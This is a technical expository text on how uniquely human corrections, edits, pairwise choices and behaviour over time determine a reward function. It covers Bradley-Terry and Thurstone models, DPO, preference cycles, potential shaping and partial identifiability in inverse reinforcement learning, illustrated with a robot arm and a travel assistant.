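Now suppose the person makes a third correction, which raises the mug by 0.8 and brings it 0.5 closer to the laptop. The three feature differences add up to zero. To fit all three corrections, weights would have to produce three positive numbers that add up to zero, which is impossible. This is the counterpart of a cycle in a record of choices. In general, no weights fit a set of corrections if positive multiples of some of the feature differences add up to zero, and otherwise some weights do.

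The person may still be perfectly consistent. They may have pushed the mug away from their own body, which the robot has no feature for. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes another method that narrows a set of candidates, and reports that the method can detect when learning has failed because the set was misspecified.

A single push cannot create a conflict like this, because any one feature difference can be fit by some choice of weights. So the robot may learn something false with no sign of an error. In the main example of *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. The push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot concludes that she wants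 it lower and keeps it low for the rest of the task.

Their solution uses the effort behind the push. If the person had wanted the arm lower, the easiest way would have been to push it straight down. A mostly sideways push is a wasteful way to lower an arm, which suggests that she had another reason. The robot therefore finds the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and calculates

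*confidence = k / 2(A − B)*,

where *A* is the squared size of the actual push, *B* is the squared size of the smallest sufficient push, and *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. In a simplified two-dimensional case, a push with a downward force of 1 and a sideways force of 3 has a squared size of 10. A downward push of 1 would have been enough, so the confidence is 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11. If the sideways force had been only 0.2, the confidence would have been 25.

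These numbers have no fixed meaning, so the robot needs examples to interpret them. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to make single pushes that changed the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these trials. The researchers then ran the calculation on the same pushes with different lists of features, some of which left out the feature the participant had meant to change. Confidence was significantly higher when the list included that feature. But even pushes aimed at a missing feature noticeably changed the known ones, which is why a robot that learns from every push makes mistakes.

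The robot uses these results to estimate the probability that a new push concerns something it has a feature for. It updates the weights almost as usual when this probability is high and hardly changes them when the probability is low.

In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot lacked the relevant feature in two of the four tasks. Each participant worked with one version that learned fully from every push and one that adjusted for confidence. When the feature was missing, the adjusted version ended up significantly closer to the ideal path, as measured by the path's features. When the feature was present, the difference was not significant. Participants reported less unintended learning with the adjusted version, but rated the two about equally on completing the task and on how well the robot understood what they wanted. That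 is unsurprising, since ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it what the person meant. The 2020 paper reports the same experiments on corrections, so it is not a replication.

### How the confidence estimate differs from a consistency test

The confidence estimate can show, like a consistency test, that none of the robot's candidate rewards explains what the person did, and it is a matter of degree, like the efficiency index for purchases. But a consistency test checks whether any stable ordering fits a whole record, while the confidence estimate measures how efficient one push was as a way to change a particular list of features.

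As a result, each can miss what the other would catch. Someone who always wants the robot's arm away from their body has stable preferences but will get low scores from a robot that has no feature for that distance. Someone who pushes the arm straight down today and straight up tomorrow, for no reason, will get a high score both times, because the robot scores each push separately.

For full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task, the 2020 paper assesses weights and confidence together, so several demonstrations can be evidence for or against the same weights. When 12 people kept the cup away from a laptop, one of the robot's three features, 10 of their 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. Confidence was low for all the weights when they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not a feature.

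When the starting position changed, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. Either feature could explain those paths, but the robot's list included only the laptop, so it mistakenly became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Other participants took a shorter path that ignored the laptop, and including their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. Varying the situation so that a path can avoid one without avoiding the other helps to resolve this kind of ambiguity, just as varied menus help to identify a ranking.

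Low confidence may mean that a feature is missing or that people don't choose their movements the way the model assumes, and Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two. They add that a longer list of features can make the problem harder to detect, because a flexible reward function can usually explain any one correction.

### Learning a reward without a list of features

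Designers can avoid choosing features by using a neural network that gives each state of the robot a score. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train such a network on comparisons. A correction should score higher than both the part of the planned path it replaced and similar paths that the computer generates by adding smooth random disturbances to the correction. A demonstration should likewise score higher than versions of it with disturbances applied to the whole path. When a person ranks two of the robot's own paths, the network learns only that one should score higher than the other, because the preferred path may still be far from ideal. The probability that one path is preferred to another follows the Bradley-Terry model.

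Much of what the network learns depends on the generated paths. The method assumes that the person would have rejected all of these paths, though they never saw them. This strong assumption is reasonable if people place the arm carefully. But if someone's hand shakes, or they stop short because they can't reach across the table, the network learns that the shaky or short path was better than nearby paths. Mehta and Losey assume that human input is better than the alternatives on average, and note that a persistent bias would break this assumption. They suggest that rankings might help, since a person who can't reach across the table can still say which of two paths ends in the right place.

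Comparisons with nearby paths also don't determine the reward of distant ones. Suppose the planned height of the mug was 25 cm, the person corrected it to 10 cm, and the computer generated alternatives at 8 and 12 cm. A reward with a single peak at 10 cm fits these comparisons, but so does one with a second, higher peak at 40 cm. A robot that maximised the second reward would lift the mug higher than the original 25 cm. If the random disturbances are very small, the network may learn accidental details of the person's movement. If they are large, it may miss details that the person cared about.

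In practice, Mehta and Losey's method worked well for tasks that the designers had not anticipated. Fifteen people, in three groups of five, each taught a robot one task using four learning methods and six pieces of feedback per method. The tasks were to carry a cup close to the table, keep away from the person, and scoop and pour. When the robot had to keep away from the person, it came closer to the ideal path with Mehta and Losey's method than with any of the three alternatives. In the other two tasks, the method beat two of the alternatives, but its advantage over the third, which imitates the person's actions directly, was not significant. The method was the only one to receive demonstrations, corrections and rankings, so part of its advantage may come from the variety of feedback.

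In simulations where the robot had every relevant feature, two feature-based methods did as well as the neural network or better after 20 pieces of feedback. When features were missing, the network usually did better. In another simulation, 500 artificial users each had random weights on three features. A method that had only two of those features got worse as it received more rankings, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. More data can therefore make the estimate worse when the candidate rewards don't include the right one.

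### What an edit to a text identifies

People also correct the drafts that language models write. Suppose a model summarises a report in 200 words, and the user cuts the summary to 120 and removes the technical terms. If the user edits deliberately, the improvement is worth more to them than the effort of making it. The new version may still not be the one they would like best, because people stop editing when the next improvement is no longer worth the effort.

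Like a push, the edit has several possible explanations. The user may want short summaries, or plain ones, or may have cut the technical passages because they were wrong. The preference may apply to every document or only to reports for a particular reader. An edit that shortened a summary but kept its technical terms would help separate the first two explanations, but even a hundred more edits that both shortened the summary and removed the terms would not.

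Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use a language model to infer the reason for a user's edit. The model writes a short description of what the user seems to want, and the system adds it to its prompt when a similar document comes up. This avoids a fixed list of features, but the model still has to choose one explanation from the many that fit. The researchers tested the method on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing the users. Their main measure was edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn a draft into the user's version. Their method had the lowest total edit distance of those they compared. They also checked the inferred descriptions against the preferences they had given the simulated users. This check isn't possible with real users, because nobody has written down their preferences.

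A system can predict edits well without recovering the preference behind them. If drafts of technical reports are always long, a preference for shorter text and a preference for plainer text may predict the same edits until the user asks for a summary of something short but technical. The effort of editing can also hide a preference, as it does with overrides. If rewriting is never worth the trouble, a system that predicts no edits will always be right but never learn that the user wanted something else.

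Edit distance is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Deleting the word "not" from an email takes one edit and can reverse its meaning, while replacing every bullet point with a dash takes dozens and may barely matter to the user.

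## How uniquely do pairwise choices fix a reward model?

Developers fit most reward models to people's choices between two drafts, which are simpler records than edits. Even unlimited choices would leave part of the reward model's scores undetermined. Whether that matters depends on how developers use the scores.

### The likelihood and its free constants

Let *r(x, y)* be the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that a person prefers *y₁* to *y₂* is

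exp(*r(x, y₁)*) / [exp(*r(x, y₁)*) + exp(*r(x, y₂)*)] = σ(*r(x, y₁)* − *r(x, y₂)*),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of these probabilities. Developers choose *r* to maximise its logarithm, which is

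the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(*r(x, chosen answer)* − *r(x, rejected answer)*).

The scores enter this sum only as differences between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 40 from every score for another does not change the sum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt can distinguish them.

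Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts with two answers each. There are 20,000 scores, but the comparisons provide evidence about only 10,000 differences, which leaves one free constant per prompt. A prompt with four answers has two free constants if people compare only *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, and the data then contain no evidence about how *a* compares with *c*.

A neural network still returns a definite number for every answer. Liu and colleagues explain where such numbers come from in the simplest case, when the score is a weighted sum of features. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, cancels out, so the data cannot determine its weight. The data may determine the other weights, which then imply a definite gap between the scores of answers to different prompts.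 Nobody compared those answers, so the gap depends on the assumption that the same weights apply to every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier developers shifted the scores to average zero for each prompt. This convention makes the scores unique but adds no evidence.

### When is there a finite best fit?

If the traveller compares itineraries *a* and *b* ten times and takes *a* eight times, the best estimate of the difference in their scores is log(8/2), or about 1.39. If the traveller takes *a* all ten times, a larger difference always fits better, so no finite difference fits best. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that an undefeated option gets an infinite score.

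Ford found the general condition in 1957. A finite best fit exists, and is unique apart from the constant, exactly when each group in any two-way split of the options contains an option that has beaten one in the other group. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the same condition using a graph. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to follow the arrows from any option to every other.

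Ford's condition is almost the reverse of the strong axiom. A record of pairwise choices that satisfies the axiom has no cycles, so at least one option is undefeated and there is no finite best fit. Record C is a cycle, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, and it satisfies Ford's condition. Its unique best fit gives all three itineraries the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. A finite, unique set of Bradley-Terry scores is therefore no evidence that the person has a stable ranking.

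If someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model repeats each comparison enough times, every option loses at least once to each option it is compared with. Ford's condition then requires only that a chain of comparisons link any two options. But a prompt with two answers and one label can never satisfy Ford's condition. In practice, the scores stay finite because developers limit them or stop training early, and because the network uses the same weights for many prompts.

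The precision of the estimates also depends on which items are compared. Suppose ten itineraries are about equally good, and the traveller makes 900 choices. If the traveller compares each itinerary 100 times with the next one in a chain, the estimated difference between neighbours has a standard error of about 0.2, and the difference between the two ends has a standard error of 0.6. If the traveller instead compares one itinerary 100 times with each of the other nine, the difference between any two of those nine has a standard error of about 0.28. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) describes the error as depending roughly on how efficiently information spreads through the comparison graph.

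### Why mistakes show the strength of a preference

A traveller who never made a mistake would always choose *a* over *b*, whether the utilities were 4 and 3 or 100 and 3. If the traveller sometimes chooses *b* by mistake, but does so less often when the difference in utility is large, the frequency of each choice shows how large the difference is. Noisy choices therefore provide cardinal as well as ordinal information, provided that we know how the error rate depends on the difference.

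The scale of the scores depends on how noisy the choices are, as it does for a robot's weights, so a traveller who only became more careful would seem to have stronger preferences. The scores also cannot show whether a preference is weak or the comparison is hard to make.

The shape of the noise matters as well. Bradley-Terry is the logistic case of a larger family of models. In the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, the appeal of each option varies from one choice to the next according to a normal distribution. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the resulting probability that option *i* beats option *j*:

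Φ((*μᵢ* − *μⱼ*) / √(*σᵢ*² + *σⱼ*²)).

Here *μ* is an option's average appeal, *σ* is how much its appeal varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the probit model. The table below sets the denominator to 1 and compares the two models on two invented records. In both records, *a* beats *b* 73 per cent of the time.

| *b* beats *c* | Noise | *u_a − u_b* | *u_b − u_c* | Prediction for *a* over *c* |
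|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | Logistic | 0.99 | 0.99 | 88.0% |
| 73% | Normal | 0.61 | 0.61 | 89.0% |
| 99% | Logistic | 0.99 | 4.60 | 99.6% |
| 99% | Normal | 0.61 | 2.33 | 99.8% |

In the record with two equal steps, the predictions for *a* over *c* differ by one percentage point. Even if we knew the two 73 per cent figures exactly, the traveller would have to compare *a* with *c* about 4,000 times for this gap to reach two standard errors. The two sets of utilities have different values, but both put *b* halfway between *a* and *c*, so a change of unit turns one set into the other.

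When *b* beats *c* 99 per cent of the time, no change of unit makes the logistic and normal utilities agree. The gap between *b* and *c* is 4.6 times the gap between *a* and *b* under logistic noise, and 3.8 times under normal noise. Suppose the traveller can have *b* for certain, or join a waiting list that leads to *a* with probability 0.8 and otherwise to *c*. Under logistic noise *b* has the higher expected utility, but under normal noise the waiting list's is slightly higher. If we assumed nothing about the noise except that larger differences in utility produce more lopsided choices, we could say only that the gap between *b* and *c* is the larger of the two.

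Researchers disagree about how much the choice of model matters. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) prefers Bradley-Terry partly because it is easier to compute and gives nearly the same estimates as a standard version of Thurstone's model. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites Stern's 1992 suggestion that the exact model matters little in applications, but finds that the choice can make a significant difference to inferences about the parameters. Stern's view looks reasonable for predicting ordinary choices, but it is less safe when a system uses the size of the scores to weigh risks.

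### Most pairs have only one label

Estimating a figure like 73 per cent requires several judgements of the same pair, but annotators judge most pairs in these datasets only once. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single choice shows which option the annotator preferred but not how strongly. Without a separate measure of strength, such as how long the annotator took to choose, the reward model can learn strength only by generalising across comparisons.

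Suppose annotators see 100 prompts, each with one polite answer and one blunt answer, and choose the polite answer 73 times. A network that can represent only politeness will learn to score the polite answer about 1 higher than the blunt one for every prompt. But suppose the 73 prompts where annotators chose the polite answer came from customers and the other 27 came from programmers. A network that can also represent who is asking can fit the labels better by scoring the polite answer far above the blunt one for customers and far below it for programmers, with no limit on the size of either gap.

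The same 100 labels therefore fit either one mild preference that applies everywhere or two strong, opposite preferences. If the annotators judged each pair ten times, we could tell which was right, because annotators with a mild preference would often contradict themselves on the same pair. With only one label per pair, the estimated strength of a preference depends on which prompts and answers the network treats as similar.

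### When the free constants do no harm

Rafailov and colleagues give a formula for the best policy, meaning the set of probabilities for the answers to each prompt that maximises the reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model:

*π(y | x)* = *π_ref(y | x)* exp(*r(x, y)*/*β*) / *Z(x)*.

Here *π_ref* is the starting model, known as the reference model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The divisor *Z(x)* is the sum of the numerators over all answers to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant *f(x)* to every score for a prompt multiplies both the numerators and *Z(x)* by exp(*f(x)*/*β*), so the policy does not change.

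For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability and *β* is 1. Scores of 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, and so do scores of 101 and 100. Developers who use the scores only to train such a policy therefore do not need to know the constants.

Changing the unit of the scores, however, changes the predicted probabilities. Scores of 2 and 0 would raise the better answer's probability to 88 per cent. Developers can compensate for a change of unit by changing *β*, but no single value of *β* can correct an error in the relative size of the gaps, such as the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 in the example above.

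### When they do

Suppose the travel assistant's reward model gives the best train to York a score of 2 and the best train to Penzance a score of −3. The traveller may not be happier with the York train, because each trip has its own free constant. Developers who keep only the highest-scoring answers in a whole dataset make the same mistake of comparing scores across prompts. They can avoid it by choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to the same prompt.

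A fixed threshold has the same flaw. If the assistant asks the traveller before booking anything that scores below zero, it will ask about every train to Penzance, but adding 4 to those scores would make it book the best one without asking. Comparisons between trains to Penzance cannot show which set of scores is right. If the traveller also compared the trains with the option "ask me first", the developers could give that option a score of zero for every trip, and a score below zero would then mean that the traveller would rather be asked.

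Combining two reward models can also go wrong. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 1 for helpfulness, and another scores them 0 and 1 for safety. If we sum the scores, the first answer wins by 3 to 2, and adding a constant to either model's scores would not change the winner. But a cautious developer might rank each answer by its lower score, in which case the second answer wins by 1 to 0. Adding 5 to both safety scores fits the safety comparisons equally well, but the first answer then wins by 3 to 1.

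Simply adding the scores is also unreliable, because each model's unit depends on how noisy its annotators' choices are. If the safety annotators had been more consistent, with log-odds three times as large, the safety scores would have been 0 and 3. The second answer would then have had the higher total, 4 to 3, even though no annotator's ranking had changed.

### Direct preference optimisation in the same terms

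Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Solving that formula for the reward gives

*r(x, y)* = *β* log[*π(y | x)* / *π_ref(y | x)*] + *β* log *Z(x)*.

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and train the language model directly to maximise that likelihood. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent reward functions contains one of this form, so using only this form excludes no set of preferences that Bradley-Terry can represent.

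DPO therefore depends on the ambiguity in Bradley-Terry being harmless. It picks the one reward function in each class that makes *Z(x)* equal to 1. That function depends on the reference model as well as on people's preferences, so scores derived from a DPO-trained model are no more comparable across prompts than those of an ordinary reward model.

The comparisons also don't fully determine the policy. Suppose the reference model gives *a* and *b* a probability of 0.4 each and all other answers 0.2 in total. People compare only *a* and *b*, and prefer *a* 73 per cent of the time. With *β* set to 1, a policy that gives *a*, *b* and the other answers probabilities of 0.54, 0.20 and 0.26 fits these choices, but so does one that gives them 0.27, 0.10 and 0.63. The second policy puts most of its probability on answers that nobody judged. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026)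 reports a theorem that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed dataset, need data that cover everything the policy might produce. For methods that generate new answers during training, the data need only cover what the best policy would produce.

DPO has the same problem with an option that never loses. If *a* always beats *b*, DPO's training objective keeps improving as the probability of *b* falls towards zero, however large *β* is. Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative, identity preference optimisation, that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers. This stops training from pushing the probability of *b* ever closer to zero, but developers choose the size of the gap rather than estimate it.

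### What training recovers when no Bradley-Terry utility fits

A Bradley-Terry utility exists only if the odds around every cycle multiply to one, and real choices may not satisfy this. Developers can still fit the model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data.

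Because of that weighting, developers' choice of pairs can change the ranking even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each 70 per cent of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores are equal. If the pair *a* and *b* is ten times as common as each of the others, the fitted ranking is *a, c, b*, and the model predicts that *a* beats *c* 59 per cent of the time, although *c* wins 70 per cent of the time in the data. If the pair *b* and *c* is the common one, the ranking is *b, a, c*.

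Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on artificial data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry choice probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model fitted them, but the closest model stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to their target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. The predictions can therefore remain inaccurate even when there are enough comparisons to estimate the scores precisely.

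The same paper shows that a Bradley-Terry utility exists if the data-generating process draws the winning and losing answers to each prompt independently. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as a winner to how often it appears as a loser. This matters for developers who, instead of asking annotators, treat a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's as losers. If the strong model uses bullet points in 60 per cent of its answers and the weak one in 20 per cent, and the answers differ in no other way, bullet points raise the score by log 6, or about 1.8, without anyone having expressed a preference for them.

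Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong violations of independence between the winning and losing answers are a warning sign. These can occur, for example, when someone corrects a draft and the edited version is recorded as beating the original. But the sign is unreliable, because a Bradley-Terry utility can exist even when independence is violated. If a prompt has only two answers and *a* wins 73 per cent of the time, the winner determines the loser, so the two are not independent, but Bradley-Terry still fits perfectly.

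Their measure of connectivity extends the idea of a linked comparison graph to neural networks. It is low when two candidate reward functions differ on the answers that developers will test but nearly agree on all the pairs in the training data. At zero, the comparisons may be unable to separate the candidates at all. The researchers prove that a model will rank pairs accurately if most true differences in score are large and connectivity is high. They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback:

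| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The results broadly fit the theory, but they come from only four datasets, and training on UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test data. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

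### Does a more detailed network help?

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how the misfit depends on what the network can distinguish. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that list, so two answers with the same embedding get the same score. The paper measures how much worse the model predicts choices pooled from many annotators than the true probabilities would. This excess loss is the sum of two parts, one from giving different answers the same embedding and the other from choices that no single set of scores can fit.

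In the paper's example, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each two thirds of the time. Answer 1 has one feature, answer 2 has another, and answer 3 has both. A network that detects only the first feature must give answers 1 and 3 the same score, so it predicts that answer 3 beats answer 1 half the time instead of two thirds. A network that detects both features can give all three answers different scores, but it still cannot fit the cycle, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, while differences in score always add up to zero. Dong and colleagues prove that the agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of the average squared sum around such cycles, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided choice.

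They also prove that, as the embedding gets more detailed, the lower limit on the embedding loss falls and the lower limit on the agreement cost rises. The embedding loss and agreement cost themselves moved in these directions in experiments with artificial data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. Their total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

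A network with a more detailed embedding can ignore the extra detail, so with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, its lowest possible loss cannot be higher than that of a network with a less detailed one. In the example with three answers, both networks do best by scoring all the answers equally, and their total loss is the same. The higher totals for large embeddings must therefore come from something other than the extra detail itself, such as limited data or the way the researchers fitted the scores.

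Another response is to model the cycles as well. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem that any set of pairwise log-odds can be split uniquely into a part that comes from scores and a part that is purely cyclic. An option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, so it depends on which options are included. If *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, all by the same log-odds, every score is zero. Adding a near-copy of *c* puts *b* first, because *b* beats both versions. With one small language model, modelling both parts improved results on a standard test of reward models by 1.23 per cent.

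### How common are cycles in human preference data?

The case for such models depends on how often people's preferences are circular, and there is little direct evidence on this. Huang and colleagues used artificial data to test how their model handles cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) made its cyclic dataset from existing ratings by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so that one answer might beat another on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness. These tests show that a model can learn cycles, but they don't show that annotators produce them.

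Other researchers have looked for cycles in language models' judgements. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested whether models judge long answers to questions transitively. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) ran a similar test with Llama 3 models on two public datasets, varying the order of the answers to reduce the effect of position. These tests cannot show how often human annotators produce cycles, although the *LFQA-HP-1M* dataset contains 1.3 million human judgements.

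*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer. Its developers classified about three quarters of their pairs as objective, and found that cycles and conflicting labels were concentrated in the rest, which were more subjective. They give no overall rate of cycles, and still train a Bradley-Terry model as an approximation. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, at least one cycle in the majority's preferences becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. It does not establish what share of comparisons such cycles affect.

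The way developers collect comparisons can also hide cycles. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) notes that OpenAI built its training comparisons from rankings of several answers, and a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. The same paper found that removing cycles from preference data improved results on several tasks, and concludes that most observed cycles are noise. That may be true, but a model that can only learn a ranking might also do better without real cycles. To tell real cycles from noise, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same pairs again and see which cycles recur.

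## How uniquely does behaviour over time fix a reward?

Each choice on a journey affects which choices come next. Someone who boards a slow train may like slow trains, or may want to reach a station where the fast ones stop. To infer a reward from behaviour over time, a researcher has to separate what a person values now from what they expect to gain later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this the fundamental challenge of the field.

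The usual model is a Markov decision process. For the traveller, the states are stations and the actions are the trains they can board. A delay may mean a missed connection, so transition probabilities give the chance that each action leads to each next state. Every step has a reward, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a path is the sum of its discounted rewards, where each reward is multiplied by a factor γ once for every earlier step. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third.

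### How rewards can move along a path

Suppose the traveller goes from home to York and then to Edinburgh, with a reward of 0 for the first leg and 1 for the second. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Rewards of 9 and −9 give the same return, because 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9.

The second pair of rewards comes from the first by potential shaping. This gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and changes every reward by the rule

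new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Here York has a potential of 10 and the other stations have zero. Travelling to York adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving York subtracts 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the start after discounting. The potentials cancel along any complete path, except for the potential of the starting state. The total reward of every path from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best path stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

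The discount factor has to stay the same, though. Suppose a coach goes straight from home to Edinburgh for a reward of 0.95. With γ at 0.9, the coach is worth more than the train under both sets of rewards, 0.95 against 0.9. If the traveller becomes more impatient and γ falls to 0.5, the train is worth 0.5 under the original rewards but 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 under the shaped ones. An assistant that had learned the shaped rewards would wrongly book the train.

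### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains after unlimited data of various kinds. They treat a data source as a function from rewards to the data they would produce, such as behaviour or comparisons. Even unlimited data can only narrow the reward down to the group of reward functions that would produce the same data.

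The data are good enough for a particular use, such as computing an optimal policy, if reward functions that produce the same data always lead to the same result. For example, the reward functions (0, 1) and (9, −9) produce the same behaviour. A developer who wants the best route under the current timetable can use either, but one who wants to know which leg the traveller enjoyed needs to know which is correct.

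Behaviour can also fail to determine how rewards differ between the possible outcomes of a single action. Suppose a train makes its connection half the time. Rewards of 1 for making the connection and −1 for missing it have the same average as rewards of 100 and −100, so a traveller who maximises the expected return would act the same way under both. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves these averages S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. Changing the reward of a step that cannot happen is also S′-redistribution.

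The table gives their results. A complete path begins at one of the possible starting states, while a fragment can begin anywhere and have any length. The results assume that the researcher knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities and, for noisy data, how noisy the person's behaviour is.

| Unlimited data | What stays free |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, with every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
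| Noisily rational behaviour in every state | Potentials; redistribution between outcomes |
| Exact returns of complete paths | Potentials that are zero at every starting state; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Potentials that are equal at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The unit; rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and signs of the rewards |
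| Noiseless comparisons of complete paths | At least the unit, potentials that are equal at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable steps |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete paths | The unit; potentials that are equal at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |

The row for noisily rational behaviour covers two models. In the first, the person makes a mistake less often the more reward they would lose by it if they acted perfectly afterwards. In the second, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so they take their own later randomness into account. The reward can vary in the same ways under both models without changing the behaviour.

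Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step because one of the two fragments can be empty. If a person whose noise parameter *β* is 1 prefers a step to no step 73 per cent of the time, the step's reward is about 1. An annotator might find such a comparison hard to understand, so this result applies more to the model than to any real dataset.

### Why noise helps

As with Bradley-Terry scores, the frequency of mistakes shows the size of a difference in reward. That size matters when actions have uncertain outcomes, as in this example adapted from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). A safe train has a reward of 0. A tight connection succeeds half the time, for a reward of 11, and otherwise fails, for a reward of −10. The tight connection averages 0.5, so it is the better choice. If success were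 worth only 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe train would be better.

A person who makes no mistakes ranks success above the safe train and the safe train above failure whether success is worth 11 or 9, so no number of their comparisons of outcomes can show which train to take. A noisy person's comparisons can, but the number needed depends on the noise, and theorems about unlimited data do not account for this. If *β* is 1, this person prefers the safe train to success about once in 60,000 comparisons when success is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is worth 9. If *β* is 0.1, the rates are 25 and 29 per cent, and about 500 comparisons would separate them by two standard errors.

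### Combining sources of data

Skalse and colleagues call two data sources incomparable if each can separate some reward functions that the other cannot. They prove that combining such sources narrows down the reward further than either does alone. For example, noisily rational behaviour determines the reward's unit but leaves redistribution free. Preferences between lotteries leave the unit free but rule out redistribution for every step the person can reach. Unless the person is indifferent to everything, the only freedom left after combining the two is in the rewards of unreachable steps and in potentials that are equal at all starting states.

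Most of the sources in the table leave potentials of that kind undetermined, so combining data from one environment often helps less than developers might hope. Most of these sources are still good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is noiseless comparisons, for the reason the tight connection illustrates.

### When the environment changes

A reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can imply any average reward in a new one. Suppose the true rewards for the train that makes its connection half the time are 1 for making it and −1 for missing it. The average reward is 0, as it would be with rewards of *x* and −*x* for any *x*. If a new timetable raises the chance of making the connection to 60 per cent, the average becomes 0.6*x* − 0.4*x* = 0.2*x*. The true average is now 0.2, but an *x* of 100 would give 20, and an *x* of −100 would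 give −20.

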